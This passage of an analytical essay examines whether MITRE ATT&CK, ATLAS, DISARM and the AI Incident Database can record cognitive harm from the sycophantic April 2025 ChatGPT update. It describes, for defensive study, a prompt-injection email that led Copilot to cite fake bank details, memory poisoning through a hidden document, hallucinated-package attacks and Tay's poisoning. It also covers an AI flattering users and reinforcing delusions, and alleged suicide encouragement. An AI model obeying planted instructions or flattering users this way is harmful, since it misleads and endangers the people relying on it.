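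A second phase of the research covered the logs that analysts need for this. *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026) scores sources of log data on six measures, including how precise the data is, how much noise it adds and whether it helps to reveal intent. The scores are meant to help security teams collect the most useful logs and waste less time on false alarms.

An analyst who applied this method to the April update would find that authorised staff had changed their own company's product in a planned release. There was no sign of an intruder before or afterwards, and no outside intelligence pointed to an attack. The analyst would correctly conclude that the activity was benign and close the case, and better logs would only make the analyst more certain. That conclusion is enough for `ipconfig`, because a technician who reads network settings hurts nobody, but it misses the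 harm in the April update because the flattery came from the legitimate release itself.

The method works because, for most ambiguous techniques, an action not meant as an attack is also harmless. But even in ordinary IT, an administrator who wipes the wrong server can destroy as much data as an attacker, and ATT&CK is not designed to record such mistakes.

Dropping intent would also remove much of ATT&CK's structure. The two entries for deleting files would no longer differ in any important way, and the tactics would need new headings. Someone could still copy the layout for a separate, possibly useful catalogue of harmful assistant behaviour, perhaps organised by kind of harm instead of attackers' goals.

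Strom and colleagues make a similar distinction. They encourage others to apply their method outside computer networks, for example to misinformation, but say the results are not ATT&CK models. They also consider fields where no adversaries operate, possibly including building control systems. They suggest filling a model of such a field with theoretical attacks or ones devised by professional testers, so it would still be a catalogue of attacks. MITRE has since created a separate catalogue for fraud. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* lists a framework called F3 that covers the tactics and techniques of fraudsters, who are also adversaries.

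### What ATT&CK gains by staying narrow

ATT&CK covers only what attackers do, which makes it easier to test defences. A security team can have colleagues carry out a technique on the company's network and see whether anyone notices. It can repeat the test after changing its defences, or use the same technique to compare two products. The evidence rule helps the team focus these tests on attacks it is likely to face.

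The focus on goals also makes the catalogue stable. Strom and colleagues expect tactics to change slowly because attackers' goals do. New technology therefore often fits under old headings. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and matched all 13,873 observed actions to version 18 of ATT&CK. They found no entry for an AI agent that runs a whole chain of attack steps by itself, the behaviour that set the most dangerous attackers apart. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to cover it. Version 20 has since added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, though attackers' use of AI created the need for them.

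MITRE (2026) cites a 2022 survey by an independent analyst in which more than 80% of North American organisations rated ATT&CK "critical" or "very important" to their security operations strategy. The survey measured opinion, so it does not show that ATT&CK prevents break-ins, but a shared vocabulary is most useful when many people use it.

Adding harms without attackers would put some of this at risk. Strom and colleagues already warn that alerting on every use of `ipconfig` would be excessive. A company's security team mostly monitors logins, files and network traffic, so it would be unlikely to notice that an employee's conversations with an assistant were reinforcing a delusion. Even if it did, none of ATT&CK's 44 mitigations for company networks was written to help that employee.

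## MITRE ATLAS: harm to users as an attacker's result

ATT&CK has no technique for harming the person who uses a product. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has one called User Harm, so it seems to fit the April 2025 ChatGPT update better. ATLAS dates from October 2020, and its July 2026 release has 101 techniques under 16 tactics, along with 37 mitigations and several dozen case studies.

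Fourteen of the 16 ATLAS tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers ways of reaching a model, such as through a public chatbot. AI Attack Staging covers preparations, such as training a copy of the target model to practise on. All 16 descriptions begin with the words "The adversary is", followed by an aim such as stealing passwords or avoiding detection. MITRE links every technique to at least one tactic, and therefore to an adversary's goal.

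ATLAS defines the Impact tactic slightly more broadly than ATT&CK does. An adversary may try to "erode confidence in" AI systems, as well as manipulate, interrupt or destroy them. Flattery from an AI product tends to make users trust it too much, which the description of Impact does not cover.

### External Harms and its sub-techniques

User Harm is one of five sub-techniques of External Harms, a technique under Impact. MITRE defines External Harms as adversaries abusing "their access to a victim system" and using its resources or capabilities to cause harm outside it that furthers their goals. The harm can affect the organisation, its users or the general public. For example, if a criminal hijacked a bank's chatbot and used it to persuade customers to send money, the customers' losses would be an external harm. ATLAS therefore already includes harm to people, although its description of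 Impact mentions only AI systems and data.

The sub-techniques differ in whether their own wording requires an attacker.

| Sub-technique | Harm described | Attacker in its own wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Harm | Loss of money or property through theft, fraud, forgery or pressure | Yes |
| Reputational Harm | Loss of public trust in an organisation, for example after a scandal | No |
| Societal Harm | Harm to the public or a vulnerable group, such as children who see vulgar content | No |
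| User Harm | Financial, reputational or other harm to individuals | Yes |
| AI Intellectual Property Theft | Economic loss to an organisation whose model or data someone steals | Yes |

The definition of Societal Harm, read on its own, would cover much cognitive harm. It requires only a harmful outcome for the public or a vulnerable group, and people prone to delusions are such a group. Reputational Harm would cover the embarrassment the update caused OpenAI. User Harm fits less well because its definition refers to "individual victims of the attack". An analyst applying these definitions literally could record the damage to OpenAI's reputation more easily than the damage to any one user.

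But MITRE marks each sub-technique as a special case of External Harms, so an event must be an external harm in MITRE's sense to count as a societal harm. External Harms describes adversaries who abuse their access to further their goals by causing harm. The April update does not qualify, because OpenAI was not abusing its access and had nothing to gain from harming users, though it may have gained from their enjoying the flattery.

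### Which harms have defences

MITRE describes mitigations as ways to prevent "an attack from being successfully executed". It links three of them (access controls, encryption and keeping models off users' own devices) to AI Intellectual Property Theft, one of the five sub-techniques of External Harms. It links none of the 32 mitigations numbered M0005 to M0036 to the other four sub-techniques or to External Harms as a whole. The five earlier mitigations involve publishing fewer technical details, protecting models that classify or forecast, and limiting how often people can query a service, so they would not stop a chatbot from flattering users. PromptRiskDB's *External Harms*, a third-party copy of ATLAS data, also shows no defences for the technique.

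MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, D3FEND, links defences to attacks through "artifacts". These are digital objects, such as files or network traffic, that an attack affects and a defence can monitor or protect. MITRE's *External Harms*, the D3FEND page for the technique, lists no artifacts "(yet)" and includes an invitation to contribute some. MITRE's *User Harm* and *Societal Harm* pages list none either. This may only mean that nobody has added any. Although a user's belief is not a digital object, someone could plausibly list a chat transcript as an artifact.

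ATLAS contains defences that would have been useful in April, although MITRE links them to other techniques. One is Generative AI Guidelines, which covers instructions to a model about its role, tone and limits, including system prompts. OpenAI took this kind of measure on 27 April, when it made an emergency change to ChatGPT's system prompt. Another is Generative AI Guardrails, which includes checking a model's answers for unsupported claims before the user sees them.

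A third is Generative AI Model Alignment, which means training a model to follow human values or goals. MITRE lists reinforcement learning from human feedback as a common method, and a new feedback signal probably helped make ChatGPT more sycophantic. MITRE also warns that further training can remove existing alignment, and recommends a comprehensive plan for testing the updated model's safety. This closely describes what went wrong at OpenAI, but MITRE presents it as advice on using a defence. MITRE links alignment to nine things attackers do, such as tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules, but ATLAS has no entry for alignment training that itself makes a model harmful.

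### Hallucinations and misplaced trust

Chatbots sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present invented information as fact. Two ATLAS techniques exploit this. In Discover LLM Hallucinations, an attacker asks a chatbot to recommend things such as software packages and looks for any that don't exist. In Publish Hallucinated Entities, the attacker creates a malicious package under one of the invented names and waits for the chatbot to recommend it to somebody else. This can also work on users of other chatbots, because different models sometimes invent the same name. In one ATLAS case study, the security companies Vulcan Cyber and Lasso Security investigated the risk with ChatGPT.

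If a chatbot invents a dose for a medicine and the user takes it, the chatbot has made the same kind of mistake and the results may be worse, but neither technique applies because nobody exploited it. MITRE lists Discover LLM Hallucinations under the Discovery tactic, which covers what an attacker learns about a target. Some of the defences MITRE links to the technique would still protect both users, because guardrails, guidelines and alignment can all reduce hallucinations whether or not an attacker is looking for them.

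ATLAS treats misplaced trust in much the same way. In Retrieval Content Crafting, an attacker writes a document for an assistant to find when a user asks a particular question. MITRE notes that this "abuses the trust the user has in the system". In LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation, the attacker makes the assistant's answer look more reliable than it is, for example by changing its tone or citations.

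Researchers from the security company Zenity combined the two in an exercise against Microsoft 365 Copilot in August 2024. They sent an email that listed their own bank details as those of a company the victim might need to pay. It also contained instructions for Copilot to use and cite only that email. An employee who asked Copilot where to send the money would have received the researchers' account number, with a citation that made it look trustworthy.

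An assistant can also win unearned trust without any attacker. MITRE includes made-up citations among the things an attacker might add, but chatbots also make up citations without being asked. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery alone raised people's trust. MITRE also lists the manipulation of trusted output under the tactic Defense Evasion, because a trusting user is less likely to notice the attacker. Under that tactic, the user's false confidence matters mainly because it helps hide the attacker, though it may itself be the harm to the user.

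In the technique closest to cognitive harm, an attacker plants instructions in the notes that some chatbots keep about a user between conversations. MITRE gives "manipulating the user" as a possible purpose. In one case study, a researcher hid instructions in a shared Google document. When a user referred to the document in ChatGPT, the instructions made ChatGPT store false facts that persisted in later chats. ATLAS would also cover an attacker who used this method to feed a user's delusion over several weeks.

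### Tay and the search for a case without an attacker

"Tay Poisoning" is the ATLAS case study most like the April update. It covers Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse. MITRE lists users of the online forum 4chan as the actor and Tay as the target, and describes a coordinated attack that exploited the chatbot's ability to learn from conversations. Tay was soon directing abuse at other people, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours of its launch in March 2016.

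MITRE's entry links to the same episode in the AI Incident Database, where it is titled "TayBot", after the product instead of the attack. That suits a database that collects harmful events whether or not anyone intended them. MITRE also links to an entry in the AI Vulnerability Database, so the episode appears in three collections as an attack, an incident and a vulnerability. If Tay had picked up racist language from ordinary users who weren't trying to corrupt it, the episode could still have been an AI incident, but MITRE would have had no attack to put in ATLAS.

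The April update is close to that imaginary version of Tay. Both companies let the public's reactions shape a chatbot and then had to withdraw it. As far as anyone has reported, OpenAI's users were only saying which answers they liked. The parallel is imperfect because Tay learned while talking to people, whereas OpenAI trained a new version before releasing it. OpenAI's claim that users' ratings contributed is also tentative.

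Each of the first 58 ATLAS case studies, numbered CS0000 to CS0057, has an actor. Forty are exercises, in which researchers or security teams attacked a system to show that the attack was possible, and 18 are incidents. MITRE lists the actor as unknown in nine of the incidents, meaning that nobody has identified the attacker. For example, in December 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a tool for building AI models, and some users installed it by mistake.

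The case that most resembles an accident is "ClearviewAI Misconfiguration". Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had set up its code repository so that anybody could register an account. A researcher at the security firm spiderSilk did so and found passwords, along with the keys to storage holding 70,000 video samples. The company had made the mistake, but MITRE lists the actor as "Researchers at spiderSilk".

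An ATLAS case study doesn't require malice, but it does require someone who is working against the system, at least during a test. The people behind the exercises meant no harm, and some were testing their own employer's products. A Microsoft team can be the actor in an attack on Microsoft because it was deliberately trying to make the system fail, in order to learn what a real attacker could do. OpenAI's staff were trying to improve ChatGPT in April, so OpenAI doesn't fit that role.

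### Entering the April update

Several fields of an ATLAS case study would be easy to complete for the April update. The type is "Incident", the date is 25 April 2025 and the reporter is OpenAI. The target could be "ChatGPT users", as in MITRE's case study on hallucinated packages. The actor field is harder to complete. "Unknown" would be wrong because OpenAI is known to have released the update, and "OpenAI" would label a product team as an attacker.

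The procedure would be harder still. This part of a case study lists the attacker's steps, with a technique for each. In April the important steps were adding a reward signal based on users' ratings, running tests that did not measure sycophancy, and going ahead despite some testers' doubts. ATLAS has techniques for tampering with training data and models, but none for a developer's own bad decisions about them.

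Suppose instead that a rival company had secretly paid thousands of people to give a thumbs-up to ChatGPT's most flattering replies, and that OpenAI had trained on those ratings. An analyst could then reasonably argue that Training Data Poisoning was an early step and User Harm the last one. The resulting model could be identical to the real one, with the same replies and effects on users. ATLAS can therefore represent the harm in the April update, at least in general terms, but not its cause.

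MITRE also runs a reporting scheme, AI Incident Sharing, that might accept the update with fewer changes. MITRE (2024) describes it as a way for trusted contributors to exchange protected, anonymised data about real incidents involving AI systems. The format is based on STIX, a standard for sharing information about cyber threats. Of the details useful in a report, OpenAI could supply the affected system, the affected users and how someone detected the incident, but not an attacker.

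The scheme's stated purpose also includes preventing "external harms", and anonymity might encourage a company to report an embarrassing mistake. But a report about sycophancy would go mainly to people interested in attacks. Because only contributors receive the data, the report might not reach the psychiatrists and researchers who study how chatbots affect their users.

### Making the attacker optional

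Making the adversary optional in External Harms is the smallest change that would let ATLAS cover the April update. The definition could say that an AI system may harm people or organisations outside it, with or without an attacker. User Harm could refer to "individuals" instead of "victims of the attack". Security and safety teams could then use one label for the same injury, and MITRE could link User Harm to the guidelines, guardrails and alignment training already in the catalogue.

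This change would first break the link between techniques and goals. External Harms would still come under the Impact tactic, whose description begins with what "the adversary is trying" to do. MITRE would have to rewrite that tactic as well, or make External Harms the only one of its 101 techniques without a tactic.

The April entry would also be thin because it would contain only the last step, External Harms. In an attack, the earlier steps show how the attacker got that far and where a defender might have intervened. The entry would record that ChatGPT harmed users but not how OpenAI's training and testing led to the harm, which is what another developer would most need to know. MITRE could add techniques for poorly chosen reward signals and missing tests, but they would form a second catalogue, about mistakes in product development.

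Many other events would qualify too, such as a recruitment tool unfairly rejecting applicants or a medical system missing a tumour. For chatbots alone, Sharma and colleagues' rate for Claude implies tens of thousands of potentially serious conversations a day on a large service. Even if only a small fraction led to reportable harm, they would outnumber the attacks in ATLAS. MITRE currently labels User Harm "Realized" rather than "Feasible" or "Demonstrated". If accidents counted, a security team could no longer use that label to judge whether real attackers had harmed users.

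The lack of an attacker would affect testing less. MITRE (2026) reports that it has been developing playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. In prompt injection, an attacker gives a model instructions that make it act against its owner's wishes. The April update had no attacker to imitate, but a developer can present a model with false beliefs and bad plans and count how often it agrees, so an entry without an attacker could still include a test.

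A smaller change would be to add psychological harm to the examples in User Harm, which now mentions only financial and reputational harm. This would fit ATLAS's existing structure, since an attacker who plants false facts in a chatbot's memory can damage someone's mental health as well as their finances. ATLAS still would not cover the April update, but analysts would have a clearer label for the same kind of harm when someone causes it on purpose.

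## DISARM: influence on minds recorded as a campaign

ATLAS includes harm to people only as the last step of an attack on an AI system. DISARM is closer to the subject of cognitive harm than ATT&CK or ATLAS because it covers attempts to change what people believe, whether or not anyone attacks a computer. However, its entries describe the stages of a campaign that somebody has to run.

### From AMITT to DISARM

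DISARM began in 2018 with volunteers who thought defenders were at a disadvantage. The DISARM Foundation's *Companion Guide to the 2019 'Blue' workshop output* (2024) explains that people who spread disinformation need little coordination, whereas the many groups they affect need a shared understanding of what is happening to respond together. The volunteers modelled their catalogue on ATT&CK and published it in 2019 as AMITT (Adversarial Misinformation Influence Tactics and Techniques). Florida International University then developed its own version, SPICE. According to the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Disinformation TTP (Tactics, Techniques and Procedures) Framework* (2022), the teams merged the two in 2022 and set up a non-profit foundation to maintain the result.

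DISARM has two lists. The Red framework covers what the people behind influence operations do. According to *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)*, a guide by the disinformation investigators Debunk.org, its current version, 1.6.1, has 16 tactics and 391 techniques, including 288 narrower sub-techniques. The tactics belong to four phases. Operators first plan their goals and audience, then prepare accounts, stories and content, execute the operation, and assess how well it worked. The Blue framework lists 140 countermeasures by the earliest stage at which a defender would probably use them.

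Governments and researchers mostly use the Red list. The EU's diplomatic service chose it for its first report on foreign information manipulation, and in 2023 the EU and the United States agreed on an information-sharing standard that includes it. The foundation does not endorse the Blue list, which volunteers drew up at a 2019 workshop by writing down every response they had seen or could imagine, including censorship. The foundation rates 29 of the countermeasures as highly problematic ethically, 58 as potentially problematic and 53 as largely unproblematic.

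### Coding a fake interview

Debunk.org gives an example from before Lithuania's 2024 presidential election. Someone posing as a journalist from Meduza, a reputable Russian- and English-language news outlet, persuaded candidates to give online interviews in Russian. The operators manipulated the candidates' words to fit pro-Russian narratives, used AI to translate the interviews, dubbed them into Lithuanian and posted them on Belarus-1's YouTube channel.

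Debunk.org's analysts found that at least 11 DISARM entries applied. The invented journalist falls under Use Pseudonyms (T0128.001), and the altered interviews fall under Distort Facts (T0023) and Deceptively Edit Video (T0087.002). Dubbing into Lithuanian falls under Geographic Segmentation (T0072.001) because it aimed the videos at one country. Anyone who uses DISARM can understand these codes without reading the full report and can count how often each one recurs. For example, Distort Facts and Geographic Segmentation also appear in Debunk.org's study of a network of pro-Kremlin accounts on X.

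The codes do not record how many people watched the interviews or whether anyone believed them. Debunk.org states that DISARM does not measure reach or harm. This seriously limits its use for recording cognitive harm, because the operators aim to influence what people believe, and DISARM records only what the operators did.

### The April update, stage by stage

The table compares the April 2025 ChatGPT update with the definitions in the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Tactics*.

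| Phase | Tactic | What the April update offers |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Plan Strategy | Empty: OpenAI wanted a more intuitive personality, not a change in users' beliefs |
| Plan | Plan Objectives | Empty: no threat actor with a goal |
| Plan | Target Audience Analysis | Empty: nobody studied a group in order to influence it |
| Prepare | Develop Narratives | Empty: no story to promote |
| Prepare | Develop Content | Partial: the model wrote flattering text |
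| Prepare | Establish Assets | Empty: no accounts or organisations created to spread a message |
| Prepare | Establish Legitimacy | Empty: ChatGPT appeared under its own name |
| Prepare | Microtarget | Empty: replies suited each user, but nobody had selected an audience |
| Prepare | Select Channels and Affordances | Empty: ChatGPT was the product, not a route to an audience |
| Execute | Conduct Pump Priming | Partial: OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users |
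| Execute | Deliver Content | Partial: OpenAI released the update to everyone |
| Execute | Maximise Exposure | Empty: no flooding or cross-posting |
| Execute | Drive Online Harms | Empty: no opponents to harass or silence |
| Execute | Drive Offline Activity | Empty: ChatGPT urged impulsive actions, but there was no campaign to take offline |
| Execute | Persist in the Information Environment | Empty: OpenAI withdrew the update itself |
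| Assess | Assess Effectiveness | Partial: OpenAI measured whether users liked the update, not what they came to believe |

Twelve of the 16 stages have no match. The other four are ordinary steps in launching a product, and a newspaper redesigning its website would go through much the same ones. The match with Assess Effectiveness is especially weak, because an operator at that stage assesses whether an audience has moved in the intended direction, and OpenAI didn't intend one.

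The lack of a narrative matters most, because an influence operation usually pushes a few stories to many people. The April model instead endorsed what each user already thought. Its replies about the cereal cafe and the eating disorder had nothing in common except approval, so a fact-checker would have had no shared claim to debunk.

*Influence Operations in Social Networks* (Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and colleagues, 2025) suggests this would be unusual in DISARM. It analysed 80 operations aimed at elections and referendums, which another research team had coded, and found that 97.5% included the release of a narrative. The figure is less informative than it looks because the researchers inferred that there was a narrative because operators had posted content. Posting is still a difference, though, since Debunk.org's analysts could see and save public posts, whereas ChatGPT's replies went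 privately to one person at a time.

### An unknown operator and no operator

A list of DISARM codes has no field for the actor, which might seem to solve the problem that the April update posed for ATLAS. Debunk.org's study of the network on X found that several account names belonged to only two accounts, which their owner had renamed. One of the two posted between 140 and 533 times a day. The evidence suggested that the Belarusian state might be involved but did not prove it. Debunk.org could still code the renaming, the AI-generated posts and the appeals for donations. By the same reasoning, an analyst could code ChatGPT's flattery under Develop AI-Generated Text (T0085.001) without saying who was behind it.

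DISARM techniques still require an operator, even if nobody has identified who it is. The DISARM Foundation's *FAQs* describe the techniques as behaviours of "those who plan and execute influence operations", and its *DISARM Objects* adds that a technique can be worded as what an actor gains by doing something. OpenAI's explanation of the April update doesn't describe an influence operation.

Coding the update anyway would also distort the comparisons the codes are meant to support. An analyst counting techniques across hostile campaigns would count the update as another case of AI-generated text, and a government that received the code through the shared standard might reasonably start looking for a foreign operator.

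The foundation defines misinformation as false or misleading information presented without intent to deceive, including by mistake. A chatbot's endorsement of a false belief could qualify, but the Red list covers influence operations, which the foundation calls "disinformation" for short. The list would suit flattery well in one respect, because information does not have to be untrue to be part of an operation. An assistant that tells an angry user to stay angry, for example, may make no factual claim.

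Debunk.org pairs DISARM with a broader scheme, ABCDE, whose letters stand for actor, behaviour, content, degree and effect. ABCDE can describe more of the April update than DISARM's codes can. The actor would be OpenAI, with a note that it did not intend the flattery. The content was flattering replies, the degree was about 500 million weekly users, and the effect could include the mental health risks that OpenAI acknowledged. This record would be fairly complete, but mostly because it would be a description in plain words, to which DISARM's codes would add little.

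### Countermeasures that need no opponent

The Blue list may be easier to reuse, since some ways of protecting people work the same whatever the source of a false belief. For example, calming people down, which the list calls Dampen Emotional Reaction, doesn't require an enemy, and neither does teaching people to check what they read.

The DISARM Project's published list has 140 countermeasures, nearly all with short descriptions. Going by these descriptions, about 30 would still make sense if nobody were trying to mislead anyone. A more generous count, which includes measures such as prebunking (warning people about false claims in advance) and ignores references to an enemy, gives about 50. Some entries have no description, and the one for "Weaponise youtube content matrices" begins "God knows what this is," so another reader could easily arrive at different numbers.

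Most of the 30 are either resilience measures, which help people resist or recover from false information, or friction measures, which slow its spread. All 11 measures in the Targeting group, such as infiltrating extremist groups or suing companies that produce disinformation, need an opponent.

But many of the 30 are designed for social media. A rating system for news sites or an expiry date on old posts would not help someone talking to a chatbot. Only about a dozen could plausibly be used with chatbots. An assistant could calm an angry user. It could also encourage a lonely user to see a friend, which would correspond to Encourage In-Person Communication. A company could limit very long sessions, explain how users' ratings affect training, or show a warning before someone acts on advice. The warning would have to be specific, because in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, telling people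 that a flattering reply came from an AI did not significantly change its effect on their judgement.

Even these dozen countermeasures would mostly help users cope with a sycophantic assistant. The Blue list has no entry for a company testing its own product or withdrawing it, as OpenAI did in April. The closest entry covers redesigning platforms and their algorithms, with the stated aim of making disinformation less effective. The gap makes sense because the list is for defenders, who seldom control the source of the disinformation, whereas OpenAI controlled both the source and the response.

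Researchers also tend to judge countermeasures by their effect on the opponent. Miguel Serrano and Sessa, of the research group EU DisinfoLab, extended the Blue list while studying responses to a disinformation campaign called Doppelganger. They propose nine measures of a response's impact. Six concern the people behind the campaign, such as whether a response costs them money, makes them easier to identify or deters them. The other three concern cooperation and awareness among defenders. None measures whether the audience's beliefs became more accurate, so a programme that taught users to question a chatbot's praise could score poorly. EU DisinfoLab (2026) has since published a template with a category for media literacy, which it describes as giving people the critical thinking skills to recognise and resist disinformation. This category comes closer to measuring what users need, although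 the template is for protecting elections.

### Human weaknesses without an exploiter

The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy, an online catalogue connected with the Cognitive Security Institute, starts instead from the features of human and machine thinking that somebody could exploit. It has three classes of entry. A vulnerability is a feature of how a person or machine processes information, an exploit is a mechanism that acts on that feature, and a technique is a method of applying the exploit. The catalogue compares them to a threaded hole, a bolt and a wrench.

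One vulnerability is people's need to return favours. The exploit is to make someone feel they owe a favour. One technique is to ask for something large, wait for a refusal and then ask for what one wanted all along. The second request looks like a concession, so the other person feels obliged to make one too.

The catalogue describes vulnerabilities as "potentialities for misuse" rather than defects, and notes that a mind or machine usually stops working without them. People's tendency to return favours, for example, can be exploited, but society depends on it. NIST, by contrast, defines a vulnerability as a weakness. The catalogue's description suits cognitive harm because enjoying agreement is a normal part of getting on with other people.

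The April update has two of the three parts. The vulnerability is that people like to hear they are right, and the exploit, in the sense of a mechanism, is an assistant that agrees with them. The third part, a technique applied by a person, is missing because the flattery was a side effect of training, but the exploit still acted on the vulnerability.

DISARM defines a threat actor as anyone who is not completely transparent about their intentions, which is broad enough to include a salesperson or a friend planning a surprise party. ChatGPT's flattery would still be unintended even if a critic counted OpenAI as a threat actor for wanting people to use ChatGPT more often, because that would show only that OpenAI intended to attract users.

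A draft of version 2.0 comes closer to the real causes. It divides the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy into four layers: physical structure, internal thinking, relationships with others, and formal rules. The relationships layer includes language models that agree with others against the evidence, which is close to sycophancy. The rules layer includes reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well in a way that defeats its designer's purpose. According to the draft, an AI modelled on a person may also act exploitatively without malice, because its behaviour does not fit the goals of an individual, a company or society. Neither ATT&CK nor ATLAS has a comparable statement. But the draft presents all this as part of an "attack surface", the set of openings through which someone could manipulate a person or machine.

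The catalogue's descriptions of psychological vulnerabilities would still be true if nobody exploited them. People would still return favours, and tired people would still find temptation harder to resist. Some of the catalogue's fields would also remain useful, especially the one for conditions that make a vulnerability stronger or weaker. For example, an entry on the wish for agreement could use this field to record that loneliness or a very long conversation makes flattery more persuasive, if researchers found evidence for it.

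Other fields in the catalogue would have to change, because it grades how well established an entry is partly by whether criminals use it, and the smallest scale at which it classifies events is one attacker and one target. A safety catalogue would also need a narrower test for including a trait, since "potentialities for misuse" without any misuse could cover almost every human trait. The test could require evidence that a trait leads to harm when a particular kind of product acts on it. Each entry would then describe a hazard that involves both the person and the product, and the product would usually have to change because people can't do without most of these traits.

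## The AI Incident Database and the need for a specific event

An analyst would have to invent an attacker to enter the April 2025 ChatGPT update in an attack catalogue. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, accepts accidental and negligent harm as well as malicious harm. Its records have a label for intent, but editors don't require intent to include a case.

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, describes starting the AI Incident Database in 2018 because AI companies kept repeating the same mistakes and lacked the kind of shared failure record that aviation has. The database opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it. By May 2026 the database held 6,173 reports. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 new incidents between May and July of that year.

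### How editors decide what to include

The database's current rules date from October 2026. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes reports from incidents. A report is a source, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident is the editors' own short record of an event in which an AI system allegedly contributed to harm or near harm. Several reports can support one incident.

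An issue is an alleged harm that has "yet to occur or be detected". The database's organisers proposed this second category after editing more than 2,000 reports, because some useful submissions described a danger but didn't meet the criteria for an incident.

Editors ask five questions about a possible incident:

1. Is there a specific event? A traceable series of events can count, but a general risk or trend can't.
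2. Can they identify an AI system? They don't need to know the exact model.
3. Did the system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or credible near harm, to someone or something they can identify?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

For the third question, they use a but-for test, judging whether this particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Suppose a chatbot tells a man with chest pains that he needn't see a doctor, and he collapses at home. The chatbot helped to cause the harm if he had been about to call an ambulance, but probably didn't if he had already decided to stay in bed. The system doesn't have to be the only or main cause, and a record doesn't mean that the developer broke the law.

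The threshold for harm is fairly low. Psychological harm counts, and so does an unjustified account suspension or a court filing that a lawyer had to correct. A user's annoyance doesn't count, nor does a routine service outage, even if thousands of people complain. Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to treat scale as a substitute for harm. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a bank employee who stops a customer from sending money to a fraudster using a cloned voice.

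A false or offensive chatbot reply does not by itself count as an incident. Editors look for signs such as a user relying on the reply, repeated harmful interaction or psychological injury. For harm that continues over time, they look for a bounded deployment with traceable decisions. Atherton and McGregor class a study as an issue if it reports a pattern or a statistical disparity without identifying the events behind it.

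Editors can depart from these rules when a strict reading would make a record less accurate. They have also applied the current criteria to old entries. The AI Incident Database's *Researchers* page shows that they downgraded Incident 21 to an issue. It concerned a 2016 language test in which the best AI systems did only slightly better than chance, a result that harmed nobody.

### Influence without a date

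Suppose a woman talks to an assistant most evenings about a difficult colleague, and the assistant sympathises. Eight months later she is convinced that the colleague is sabotaging her, and the two no longer speak. No single reply was false or cruel. She can't name the day she changed her mind, and she wouldn't describe herself as harmed. An editor of the AI Incident Database would have no event with a date, no complaint and no harmful output to quote. If she resigned because of the belief, the editor would have enough to record an incident.

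The missing date is the easiest of these problems to solve. If the date of an event is unknown, editors can use the date of a lawsuit or, as a last resort, the date of the report. But this helps only if they already know that an event happened.

The table applies the five questions to four examples.

| Question | Lawsuit over one death | April 2025 update | OpenAI's population estimates | Experiment on flattery |
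|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific event? | Yes, a death | Yes, a release | Doubtful | Only the experimental sessions |
| Identifiable AI system? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did it help to cause harm? | Alleged, and OpenAI disputes it | No specific harm to test | The estimates can't show this | It changed the group's average answers |
| Harm or near harm? | Yes | No identified victim | Signs of distress, plus reported injuries | A firmer opinion, with no known consequence |
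| Adequate evidence? | Yes, for an allegation | Yes, about the release | Yes, for a rough estimate | Yes, about averages |
| Result under the guide | Incident | Issue | Probably an issue, but recorded as an incident | Issue |

### A lawsuit over one user's death

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* (2025) reports allegations that ChatGPT gave him details of suicide methods and at times discouraged him from confiding in his family. His parents also allege that OpenAI's design choices encouraged dependence.

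He had reportedly used ChatGPT since late 2024 and talked with it about suicide from January. The editors dated the incident to the day of his death and explained the choice in a note. They could also have chosen March, when he had reportedly made earlier attempts. He died two weeks before the April update, so his death can't be evidence of that update's effects.

OpenAI contests the case, arguing that Raine had misused ChatGPT, according to press reports in the OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025). The editors can still include the death because they record public allegations and leave responsibility for the courts to decide.

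The database records other deaths in a similar way. Its *Vulnerable chatbot users* page includes a young woman whose mother, a journalist, wrote an essay about her daughter's conversations with a ChatGPT-based chatbot. That record is dated August 2025, when the essay appeared, although the daughter had died earlier in the year. The same page links to records of a 23-year-old in Texas and a man in Colorado whom ChatGPT allegedly encouraged towards suicide.

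Cognitive harm can also qualify without a death. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1151* concerns a man who was hospitalized after manic episodes. ChatGPT had reportedly affirmed his theory of faster-than-light travel as he was becoming delusional. In another record, ChatGPT allegedly advised a Danish tenant to withhold rent and reinforced false claims about his business before he was evicted. Both records include a change in the user's beliefs, but also an outcome that other people could see. The record of Raine's death likewise includes his alleged dependence on ChatGPT.

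### The April update has evidence but no victim

The AI Incident Database's *GPT-4o* page lists no incident about the April update itself, although a record could exist under another label. The database includes the New York Times investigation that describes the update, but editors attached it to a record about Raine's death and another about OpenAI's population estimates.

The update easily meets some of the criteria. It has a release date and a named model, and OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. But neither account identifies anyone who was harmed. The best-known examples of the model's behaviour don't show harm either, because those users were joking or pretending. The size of ChatGPT's audience shows only how many people could have been harmed.

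The update is more likely to qualify as near harm. OpenAI's staff withdrew it, much as a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot in one of the guide's examples. An editor would still need evidence of events leading towards an injury, such as a user who was about to stop taking medication on the model's advice. Without that evidence, the update would be classified as an issue rather than an incident. Only incidents have titles, descriptions and lists of harmed parties, so an issue would preserve OpenAI's account but give researchers much less to search or compare.

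Finding an injured user would solve only part of the problem. Under the but-for test, editors ask whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, so they compare using ChatGPT with not using it. To blame the update, they would have to compare the late April version with the March version, which was also sycophantic. The record would probably be about the injured user, with the reward signal that may have contributed as background.

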